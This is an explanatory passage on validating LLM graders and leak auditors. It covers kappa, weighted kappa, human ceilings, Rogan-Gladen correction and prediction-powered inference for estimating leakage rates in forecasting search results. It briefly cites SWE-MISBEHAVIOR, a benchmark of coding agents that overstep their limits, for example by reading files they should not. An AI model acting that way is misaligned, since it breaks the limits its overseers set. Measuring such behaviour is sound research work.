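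Researchers disagree about which metric to use when labels are unbalanced. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests how graders assess chatbot replies to users with psychosis, uses kappa rather than F1 on the grounds that kappa copes better with unbalanced labels. The table gives little support for this, since kappa and F1 fall together. Collot, Fraser and colleagues argue in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) that kappa measures how consistently two annotators label, whereas someone choosing a grader wants to know how often it matches the truth. Balanced accuracy also stays at 89% in every row of the table.

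That stability is useful for comparing two auditors whose human checks had different shares of leaks. But it also hides the fact that 96% of the auditor's flags in the last row are wrong, which partly justifies kappa's fall.

Small samples cause a separate problem, because one or two verdicts can change kappa greatly. If people find leaks in 2 of 200 chunks and the auditor flags 2 other chunks, raw agreement is 98% but kappa is −0.01. If one of the auditor's flags had been right, kappa would have been about 0.5, and with both right it would have been 1. Something similar probably happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file-reading violations but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer kinds. The paper attributes the low values to rarity, which is a reasonable explanation, but there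 are too few examples to tell whether the grader is reliable on those violations.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) handles skewed labels by reporting raw agreement next to kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with two measures that are less sensitive to skew, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) and Gwet's AC1, for human-labelled sets that consist mostly of one label by design. Neither measure would suit a leak audit, because the program that always answers "clean" would score 0.90 on PABAK, which is 2pₒ − 1 for two labels, and 0.95 on AC1. The safest course is to publish the four counts of correct and incorrect verdicts, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

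A single kappa can also average over very different kinds of error. In the psychosis study, three graders had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

### Near misses on an ordered scale

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, giving a 3 to a page that deserves a 4 is a much smaller mistake than giving it a 0. Quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account by squaring the distance between the two scores:

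weighted κ = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared difference between the human's and the model's scores for the same page. E is the average squared difference when every human score is paired with every model score, which represents chance. Suppose people give each of five pages one score from 0 to 4, and two models score the same pages.

| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Page 5 | D | Ordinary κ | Weighted κ |
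|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6.4 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

Both models match the human on three pages out of five, and E is 4 for both. On the other two pages, Model A gives a score next to the human's, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. Model B rates a harmless page as revealing the answer and a page that reveals the answer as harmless, so its agreement with the human is worse than chance.

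Weighted kappa depends on the mix of scores too. Suppose people score 10 of 100 pages as 1, the model scores 10 different pages as 1, and all the other scores are 0. The two agree on 80% of pages and never differ by more than a point. But the observed disagreement (D) is 0.2 and the disagreement expected by chance (E) is 0.18, so weighted kappa is −0.11. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports the same value for a rating scale on which scores matched exactly 78.6% of the time and were always within a point. Weighted kappa was 0.85 on another of the paper's measures, where the scores were well spread out.

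The weighting may also not suit the purpose of an audit. Confusing a 3 with a 4 receives the smallest penalty, but it changes the number of pages counted as revealing the answer.

### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues carried out the largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa for model graders. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, made by nine providers, on three collections of human-labelled comparisons. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items where one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Audits don't involve pairwise comparisons, but the same statistical problems apply to them.

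The table shows 5 of the 21 graders, with each one's rank by kappa in brackets.

| Grader | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3% | 0.44 (12) | 0.69 (6) | 0.88 (3) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
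| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 (18) | 0.29 (19) | 0.62 (21) |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement, depending on the grader, and the average gap was 38.6 points. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well these models judge.

Correcting for chance lowers Gemini's agreement with people on MT-Bench, but it can't explain the whole drop from 84.9% raw agreement to a kappa of 0.51. Graders can choose the first answer, the second or a tie. If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be a third and kappa would be 0.77. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, and models often disagree with people about what counts as a tie. Subtracting 40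 points from raw agreement is therefore not a reliable way to estimate kappa on other tasks.

Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues also suggest that those on MT-Bench raise it. Two raters who use three labels equally often agree by chance 33% of the time, whereas two raters who each call 5% of chunks leaks agree by chance 90.5% of the time. The gap between raw agreement and kappa can therefore be far larger in an audit of rare leaks than on MT-Bench. The program that always answers "clean" has a gap of 95 points, because its raw agreement is 95% and its kappa is 0.

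RewardBench is an extreme case because its standard loading procedure puts the preferred answer first in every pair. The human label therefore never varies, and every grader gets a kappa of exactly 0, however good it is. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, the kappas rose to between 0.62 and 0.90. A human check of a leak auditor would have the same problem if every page in the sample were clean.

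Rankings changed a lot from one benchmark to another. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its tables show 15, for Llama 3.3 70B. This is partly because all the MT-Bench kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so tiny differences reorder the list. The benchmarks also test different skills, since a model can predict which answer people like without being able to tell which one is correct. El Lahib and colleagues' auditor, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 12th, 6th and 3rd, but these rankings don't measure how well it dates a web page.

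### Consistent graders can be consistently wrong

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two graders mentioned earlier that combined strong position bias with almost unchanging verdicts. Each agreed with itself almost perfectly over repeated runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 for Qwen and 0.988 for Gemini. But answers in Qwen's preferred position won about 69% of the time, and those in Gemini's about 62%. Without position bias, the rate would be 50%. On JudgeBench, where each question has a right answer, Qwen had the third-lowest kappa of all the graders.

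A grader is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same text again, and valid if its verdicts measure what they are supposed to. A program that always answers "clean" is perfectly consistent but has no validity as a leak auditor. High consistency can't replace human labels, which is why the validation protocol in the 21-grader study includes both consistency checks and human labels. Low consistency is more informative, because if an auditor gives the same chunk two different verdicts, one must be wrong.

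Repeating an identical prompt is also an easy consistency test to pass. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), Choi, Park and colleagues instead made small changes to the prompt, such as adding a typo, changing the line breaks or paraphrasing it. They used a statistical model from exam research to estimate each text's underlying quality from the resulting scores. A grader passed if its scores hardly varied between the versions and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality was signal rather than noise.

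When seven models rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout passed both tests. A more detailed rubric generally made the scores more stable across prompt versions. Choi and colleagues run these tests before comparing the models' scores with people's, because a mismatch with human ratings is hard to interpret if a typo can change the score. Leak auditors could easily run the same tests, which need no human labels.

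### The human check on the web audit

El Lahib and colleagues compared their auditor's scores with human scores on 134 documents. Two annotators divided the documents between them and scored each with the auditor's rubric. They reviewed each other's scores and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The researchers merged scores 0 and 1, because neither should change a forecast, and found that the auditor matched the consensus on 102 documents (76.1%). Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.85, so most mismatches were probably between neighbouring scores. F1 was 0.82 for score 4, which means that a page reveals the answer.

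These are respectable results for a five-level scale, and few other leak audits report as much. They are still weaker evidence about the 73,000 audited pages than they seem, partly because the annotators' labels also guided the development of the prompt. Picking the prompt that does best on a small set inflates its score. If ten versions each truly agreed with people 70% of the time, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 76% on 134 documents on average. Versions of one prompt share many errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Setting aside half the documents to test the final prompt would have removed this inflation.

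Severe leaks are also far more common in the sample than in the search results it represents, because El Lahib and colleagues made sure it had at least 19 documents at each score. This provides enough of these rare cases to measure. As an invented example, if 28 of the 134 documents deserved a 4, and the auditor found 23 of them but wrongly gave that score to 5 of the other 106, its F1 would be 0.82.

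If 1% of 10,000 pages reveal the answer, the same error rates would produce 82 correct 4s and about 467 false ones, and F1 would drop to about 0.25. That is probably too pessimistic, because the sample also has unusually many pages that deserve a 3, which are the easiest to mistake for a 4. If all five false positives came from 28 such pages, and 3% of the 10,000 pages deserve a 3, there would be only about 54 false 4s and F1 would be about 0.7. To choose between such estimates, researchers need the errors at each score and the true mix of scores, which they can't get from a single F1.

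Merging scores 0 and 1 also hides disagreements about which of the two a page should get, and the finding that nearly every question had at least one page scored 1 or higher depends on that distinction. The reported agreement figures cover only the severity scores, so they don't show how reliable the share of pages with any post-cutoff information is, because that share comes from the auditor's separate true-or-false field.

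One annotator scored each document, and a second then reviewed that score. People who see a score first tend to move towards it, so the consensus may contain errors that an independent reading would have exposed. Because no two people scored the same document independently, there is also no way to tell how often two people using this rubric agree, which makes it hard to say whether 76.1% is good or bad.

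### The human ceiling

Researchers compare a model's agreement with human auditors to the auditors' agreement with one another, which is often called the human ceiling. If two careful auditors agree on only 80% of pages, we shouldn't expect a model to agree with either of them on 95%.

An auditor can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other, so human agreement isn't quite a ceiling. Suppose two people each judge 90% of pages correctly and make their mistakes independently. On yes-or-no verdicts they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pages, including the 1% where both are wrong. A perfect auditor would match either person on 90%. An auditor that matches one person on 82% of pages is about as accurate as the other person and can still improve.

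A grader can look good or bad depending on which human baseline it is compared with. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how food tastes, measures how often a taster or model prefers the same product in a pair as the panel does on average, excluding the taster's own rating. The median taster scored 65.0% and the best model 66.1%, so the model did as well as a typical person. But the model was far below the 82.5% agreement between two random halves of the panel, which is higher because averaging removes much of the individual noise.

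Discussion among the human experts also affects how well a model compares with them. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their model's kappa of 0.48 on website suggestions was 67% of the human ceiling, which they measured after the experts' discussion. Working alone before the discussion, the three experts had an agreement of only 0.38 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. The model also worked alone, and by that comparison it did no worse than the experts, although the labels from after the discussion are probably a better test.

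*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a clearer gap between models and people. Ten AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by a model, and other models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%, and each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

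Four researchers rated each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. A preference entered the benchmark only if the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had rated them at least two points apart. To measure human agreement with these preferences, Baig and colleagues randomly drew a rating for each proposal from the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, and checked whether these ratings implied the same preference. They did for 77% of the 85 proposal pairs without a tie. A more conventional comparison, which requires one other researcher to have rated both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

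Before discussion and without filtering, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and the two-point gap raised it further. The human ceiling therefore depends partly on which cases the researchers kept. Such filtering makes sense for a benchmark that needs reliable answers. In a leak audit, however, dropping every page on which the annotators disagree would leave an easy sample, while the auditor would still have to judge the hard pages in the full dataset.

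The models fell short partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the rubric told graders not to do. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. So a model can match human labels poorly because it doesn't follow one instruction, and reading its explanations may reveal which one.

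### Are human labels good enough?

Feng and colleagues object to using human labels as the standard. They cite agreement between annotators of 63% on MT-Bench and 66% on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They also point out that people overlook errors in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* similarly complained that its researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which was too little to form a considered opinion.

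Errors in human labels can make an auditor look less precise than it is. Suppose 1,000 chunks contain 50 leaks, and human readers find only 40 of them. An auditor catches 45 of the 50 leaks, including 36 that the readers found, and wrongly flags 5 clean chunks. Its true precision is 90%, because 45 of its 50 flags are correct. Measured against the human labels, its precision is only 72% (36 of 50), because the nine leaks that the readers missed count as false positives.

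Feng and colleagues instead test whether a grader's preferences are logically coherent. A grader that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and swapping the order of two answers shouldn't change the winner. Across 13 models, their measures of incoherence correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with results on two established benchmarks. At least one of those benchmarks, LLMBar, relies on human labels, so the evidence for the method still depends on human judgment.

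A leak audit allows a similar test with dates. If a chunk contains nothing from after 1 March 2022, it can't contain anything from after 1 March 2023, so an auditor contradicts itself if it calls the chunk clean for the earlier cutoff and a leak for the later one. The test is easy to run and would expose some mistakes, but the program that always answers "clean" would pass it.

Human disagreement is also less of a problem when the question has a factual answer. Baig and colleagues had a model read transcripts of their researchers' discussions and classify the reasons they disagreed. Different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave accounted for 23%, and different views of what matters in a proposal for 21%. Another 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal, and 9% from not knowing relevant earlier work. When annotators date a claim, they can resolve most disagreements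 of the last two kinds by rereading the page and looking up when the fact became public. This helps less with severity scores, which are more subjective.

Looking things up takes time, so researchers may recheck only the chunks on which the auditor and the annotators disagree. This can correct real errors, but it can raise the measured agreement and never lower it. If they disagree on 20 of 200 chunks and the annotators switch to the auditor's verdict on 8 of them, agreement rises from 90% to 94%, even if both missed leaks in another 8 of the 180 chunks on which they agreed. Rechecking a random sample of those 180 as well could reveal mistakes that the auditor and the annotators share.

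## From verdicts to a leakage rate

People who audit a large dataset usually want one number from it, the share of items that contain a leak. The easiest estimate is the share the auditor flagged, but this includes false positives and leaves out the leaks the auditor missed. Let θ be the true share of leaks, r the auditor's recall and f its false positive rate, which is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. The auditor then flags a share

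p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

where rθ is the leaks it catches and f(1 − θ) is the clean items it flags by mistake.

### One auditor at two prevalences

Suppose an auditor with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 reads 10,000 pages.

| | 33% of pages leak | 1% of pages leak |
|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 3,300 | 100 |
| Leaks flagged | 2,970 | 90 |
| Clean pages flagged | 335 | 495 |
| Share of pages flagged | 33.05% | 5.85% |
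| Precision | 90% | 15% |

At 1% prevalence, the flagged share is almost six times the true share. At 33%, it is almost exactly right, but only because the 335 false positives offset the 330 missed leaks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader's errors cancel at a single prevalence, f / (1 − r + f), which is one third for this auditor. The flagged share is too high below that prevalence and too low above it.

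When leaks are rare, false positives distort the measured rate far more than missed leaks do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by at most a tenth, but false positives can multiply it. Pinterest's team therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable, and treats a sudden rise as suspect until someone has checked it.

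### Checking a low rate by hand

A filtered dataset should have few leaks left, so its auditor needs a very low false positive rate. *OracleProto* reports an audit of 10,000 search results drawn at random from those its filter had let through. GPT 6.1 Sol flagged 137 of them, and human reviewers confirmed all 137. The reviewers also read 1,000 of the 9,863 unflagged results and found no leaks, so the paper gives a leakage rate of 1.37%.

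Finding no leaks in 1,000 results doesn't mean there are none in the other 8,863. If a share x of the unflagged results leak, the chance that 1,000 random ones are all clean is

(1 − x)^1000

This chance falls to 5% when x is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. (For zero findings in n items, the limit is approximately 3/n.) At that rate, the 9,863 results would include about 30 missed leaks. The true rate in the sample could then be as high as (137 + 30) / 10,000 = 1.67%, and the auditor's recall as low as 137 / 167 = 82%. According to the paper, the check does not establish the recall or show that the false negative rate is zero. Since the 10,000 results are also a sample, the rate for everything the filter let through is uncertain by roughly another 0.2 percentage points either way.

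All of this assumes that the human reviewers made no errors. Their complete agreement with the auditor is striking, because even a false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about ten false flags. GPT 6.1 Sol's false positive rate may be that low, since the criterion is fairly clear, or the reviewers may have leaned towards its verdicts. The paper doesn't say whether they knew the model's verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed the model's verdict, while the experts who checked the grader in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) received sheets without the model's labels.

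People also overlook things they rarely find. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed slightly more, because the average student was wrong about a cancerous cell more often than right.

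Careful readers of text miss things too. For *Catching One in Five* (2026), two annotators independently looked for defects in 80 exchanges with a food-ordering chatbot, which is a different task from reading a page for a dated event. One found 15 defects and the other 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.

If the *OracleProto* reviewers had missed half of the leaks they read, finding none in 1,000 results would be consistent with a leakage rate as high as about 0.6% among the unflagged results. At that rate, there would be about 60 unflagged leaks, the overall leakage rate would be about 2.0%, and recall would be 70%.

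Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a medical labelling app. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half, rather than a fifth, of the images used to give them feedback were cancerous. The organisers of a leak audit could similarly mix known leaks into the unflagged pages, which would also show how many leaks the reviewers miss.

### One false positive can flag a whole question

Forecasting audits often count a question as leaky if the auditor flags any of its pages. If the auditor reads n clean pages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

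1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 100 clean pages per question, a 1% false positive rate per page flags 63% of clean questions. A 0.1% rate still flags about 10%, and a 5% rate more than 99%.

The "at least one page" figures from El Lahib and colleagues therefore call for caution. They reported that 41% of questions on Google had a page revealing the answer, from about 99 pages collected per question. If the auditor wrongly gave 0.53% of pages a score of 4, with errors independent across pages, it would flag 41% of questions even if no page revealed the answer. The human check was too small to rule out such a low error rate. At most 115 of the 134 hand-labelled documents deserved a score below 4, and even if the auditor gave none of those a 4, its error rate could still be as high as 2.6%.

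In the forecasting experiment, the flagged pages cut the forecaster's average error by more than half. Clean pages flagged at random could not have done that, so the result is evidence that many of the flags were correct. But some of the improvement may come from permissible pages that the auditor flagged because it had the answers.

The flags also cluster within questions. The 93 questions in that experiment averaged 2.6 pages scored 4. If independent false positives at a rate of 0.53% had produced all the flags, questions with any such page would have averaged only about 1.3. Real leaks would cluster because many pages report the same outcome, but false positives would also cluster if the auditor misread several similar pages in the same way.

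So a substantial share of the questions probably did leak, but 41% is not a precise estimate. The 98.5% figure for pages scored 1 or higher is even weaker, because a false positive rate of about 4% could produce it and no forecasting result supports it. A person could test the 41% figure by going through the roughly 161 questions and, for each one, reading the pages scored 4 until they find a real leak.

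Real leaks also accumulate across search results. The 1.37% in *OracleProto* is a rate per search result, and the filter let through about 7.6 results per forecast for GLM-5, one of the tested models. If leaks fell at random among the results, there would be at least one leak among the search results for about 10% of that model's forecasts.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the auditor's error rates are known, the equation for the flagged share can be solved for the true share:

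θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the auditor that flagged 5.85% of pages, it gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which matches the true rate of 1%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. With those error rates, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a rate of 20% at 20%, so it matters most when the raw rate is low. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

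The correction is also least reliable when the leakage rate is low, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose researchers test the auditor on 200 clean pages and it flags 10, or 5%. The true false positive rate could easily be 3% or 7%. With 3%, the corrected leakage rate would be 3.3% instead of 1%, and with 7% it would be −1.4%, which is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue also came out below zero.

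The correction can't account for missed cases when the auditor flags nothing. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five*, the model grader marked none as failing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When p is zero, the formula returns zero or a negative number, whatever the grader's recall.

A more general failure occurs when r and f are close, so that the auditor flags leaks barely more often than clean pages. The formula divides by r − f, known as Youden's J. If J is 0.85, a one-point error in the flagged share moves the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, but if r is 0.25 and f is 0.20, the same error moves it by 20 points. When r = f, the flags don't help distinguish leaks from clean pages, and the formula divides by zero.

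*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where correcting two models' results with the same error rates reversed their ranking. Mistral Large marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' results with the same pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference near zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points.

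An audit that compares two search engines, or newspapers with books, faces the same risk if researchers measure the auditor's error rates on only one of the two.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips the error rates and measures the auditor's overall bias directly. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, people label a small random sample that the model has also judged. The gap between the two rates on that sample then corrects the model's rate on everything else:

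estimate = p − (pₛ − h)

Here p is the share of unlabelled items the model flags, pₛ is the share it flags in the sample, and h is the share of the sample in which people find a leak. Suppose the model flags 5.85% of 9,500 unlabelled pages. In a random sample of 500 other pages, it flags 30 (6.0%) and people find leaks in 6 (1.2%). The model's rate is 4.8 percentage points too high on the sample, so the estimated leakage rate is 5.85 − 4.8 = 1.05%.

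A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the model's verdicts get:

estimate = h + λ(p − pₛ)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The value of λ that minimises the random error depends on how well the model's verdicts track the human ones.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the random error of each method and proves that PPI's is smaller than Rogan-Gladen's in large samples unless the grader is perfect. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the auditor with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, using 500 randomly chosen pages labelled by humans and 9,500 unlabelled pages. It shows the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, in percentage points.

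| Method | 33% of pages leak | 1% of pages leak |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.1 | 0.45 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| PPI | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| PPI++ | 1.2 | 0.42 |

At 33% prevalence, adding the model's verdicts with PPI++ improves the estimate about as much as tripling the number of human labels. At 1%, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI give worse estimates than the human labels alone, because the random error in measuring the model's many false positives is larger than the random error in the rate estimated from human labels. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.15, but the 9,500 extra verdicts then improve the estimate very little.

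Tests on real grading data lead to the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with human labels for about 10% of the comparisons. The 90% confidence intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, too wide to be useful. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven model graders corrected with Rogan-Gladen beat human labels alone on similar data, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

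Rogan-Gladen has an important advantage over PPI. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the labelled sample and the dataset have different shares of leaks, provided the error rates stay the same, while PPI does not. Suppose half of the 500 labelled pages contain leaks because the researchers collected them on purpose. The auditor flags 47.5% of the 500 pages, 2.5 points too few, so PPI adds 2.5 points to the 5.85% flagged in the dataset and reports 8.35%, when the true rate is 1%. A deliberately balanced set like the 134 documents in the web audit would cause this problem unless the researchers reweighted it.

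How people choose items to label also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier labels. Reviewers who find a leak on one website and then read more pages from it break this assumption. Newer versions of PPI allow for adaptive choices, but using them requires knowing how the reviewers chose the items.

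### Sampling flagged and unflagged items separately

When leaks are rare, a simple random sample wastes most of the human effort. At 1% prevalence, 100 random pages have a 37% chance of containing no leaks, in which case recall can't be estimated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives a similar example in which 24 of 100 answers were correct, but a random sample of five had a 24.5% chance of including none of them.

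Researchers can instead draw one sample from the flagged items and another from the unflagged ones, then weight the results by the size of each group:

θ = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where a is the auditor's precision, measured on the flagged sample, and b is the share of unflagged items in which people find a leak. Estimating recall requires both samples.

With 250 labels in each group, the standard error at 1% prevalence falls to about 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for PPI++ on a random sample of 500. But there is a 77% chance that the 250 unflagged pages would include no leak. The standard error would then be misleading, and the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1.2% for b. If b were that high, the auditor would have missed more leaks than it caught. It therefore makes sense to label more unflagged pages than flagged ones, as *OracleProto* did with 1,000 unflagged results and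 137 flagged ones.

The results need this weighting before they are reported. Without it, pooling the two *OracleProto* samples would give 137 leaks in 1,137 results, or 12%, although the estimated rate is 1.37%. Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa from a pooled sample have the same problem. The validation sample in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* covers the grader's different scores evenly, so the paper warns that its agreement figures don't describe average agreement on the full benchmark.

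Reviewers can also divide the unflagged group by risk. Pinterest's system samples posts more often if they have many views or a high score from its safety models, and weights each sampled post to correct for the uneven sampling. For a leak audit, suppose 1,000 of 9,863 unflagged pages mention a year after the cutoff. Reviewers could read 500 of those and 500 of the remaining 8,863. Each leak found in the first group would count as 2, and each leak in the second as about 17.7. Reviewers would probably find more leaks this way than in a plain sample of 1,000, but a single leak found in the second group would add almost 18 to the estimated total.

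## Deciding when a verdict can be relied on

People usually justify relying on a model grader with an argument like this:

1. The grader agreed with people on a sample.
2. The sample resembles the rest of the data.
3. The people were right.
4. The grader has not changed since.
5. So we can trust its other verdicts.

High agreement on the sample may be misleading if the metric is poorly chosen, as with the program that always answers "clean", or if researchers fitted the prompt to those documents. Researchers can expose both problems by labelling new documents after the prompt is final and publishing the counts of right and wrong verdicts.

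A sample can also be easier than the data it represents. *AgentJudgeBench* tested six graders on 3,808 records of AI agents using software tools. Agreement with the reference verdicts fell as the tasks got harder. On hard tasks with no correct solution to compare against, all six graders agreed with the reference verdicts between 77% and 82% of the time, regardless of their size. A leak auditor checked only on news pages with dated headlines could likewise be less accurate on old books. The data may also change later. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for an unchanged grader that loses agreement because it now receives different cases. Drawing the sample at random from the actual data and comparing error rates between sources would reveal such drops in agreement.

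People and models can make the same mistake. Suppose a corpus should end in 1950, and an editor's note mentions that British codebreakers read Enigma messages, which was not widely known until the 1970s. A human reader and a model may both date the information to the war and accept the note, and their agreement would then be counted as a success. Planting some leaks with known disclosure dates among the chunks would reveal the error.

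Finally, a company can update a hosted model without telling its users. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and did not measure how verdicts shift over longer periods. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes rerunning the grader on fixed items with fixed human labels, so that any shift beyond normal run-to-run variation must come from the grader.

Even if all four premises hold, they support a claim about the grader's error rate, not about any single verdict. For example, we can know that 70% of an auditor's flags are right without knowing which ones.

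### What the verdicts are for

For someone filtering a corpus, missed leaks matter most because they stay in the data, while a false positive only removes some clean text. Evidence about missed leaks has to come from chunks the auditor judged clean.

Researchers can estimate a leakage rate with an inaccurate auditor by correcting its count, provided they know its error rates on the same kind of data. An auditor that misses half the leaks could be used this way, though it would make a poor filter.

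A person has to read each flag before a report accuses a particular dataset or published result. Suppose 90% of an auditor's flags are right, and a report names ten benchmarks based on one flag each. On average it accuses one of them wrongly, and the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The person reading a flag has to check when the information became public and how the dataset's builders defined post-cutoff information, since they may have allowed schedules or predictions.

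### Five checks before using a grader

Norman and colleagues turned their results for 21 graders into a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol":

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the model answers afresh.
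4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with people's preferences and one with correct answers.
5. If agreement between runs exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the grader reliable.

One benchmark isn't enough to establish whether a model's verdicts are reliable. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 7.7% of pairs in MT-Bench but on 25.3% in the harder JudgeBench.

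The protocol specifies what to measure but sets no minimum kappa. Llama's position bias was 0.057, well within the limit, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.28. A leak audit would also need to adapt the steps designed for pairs of answers. Researchers could reorder the examples in the prompt rather than the answers. They could also replace the two benchmarks with labelled samples from two sources, such as web pages and old books.

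### Could the model replace an annotator?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three people to label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the others' labels.

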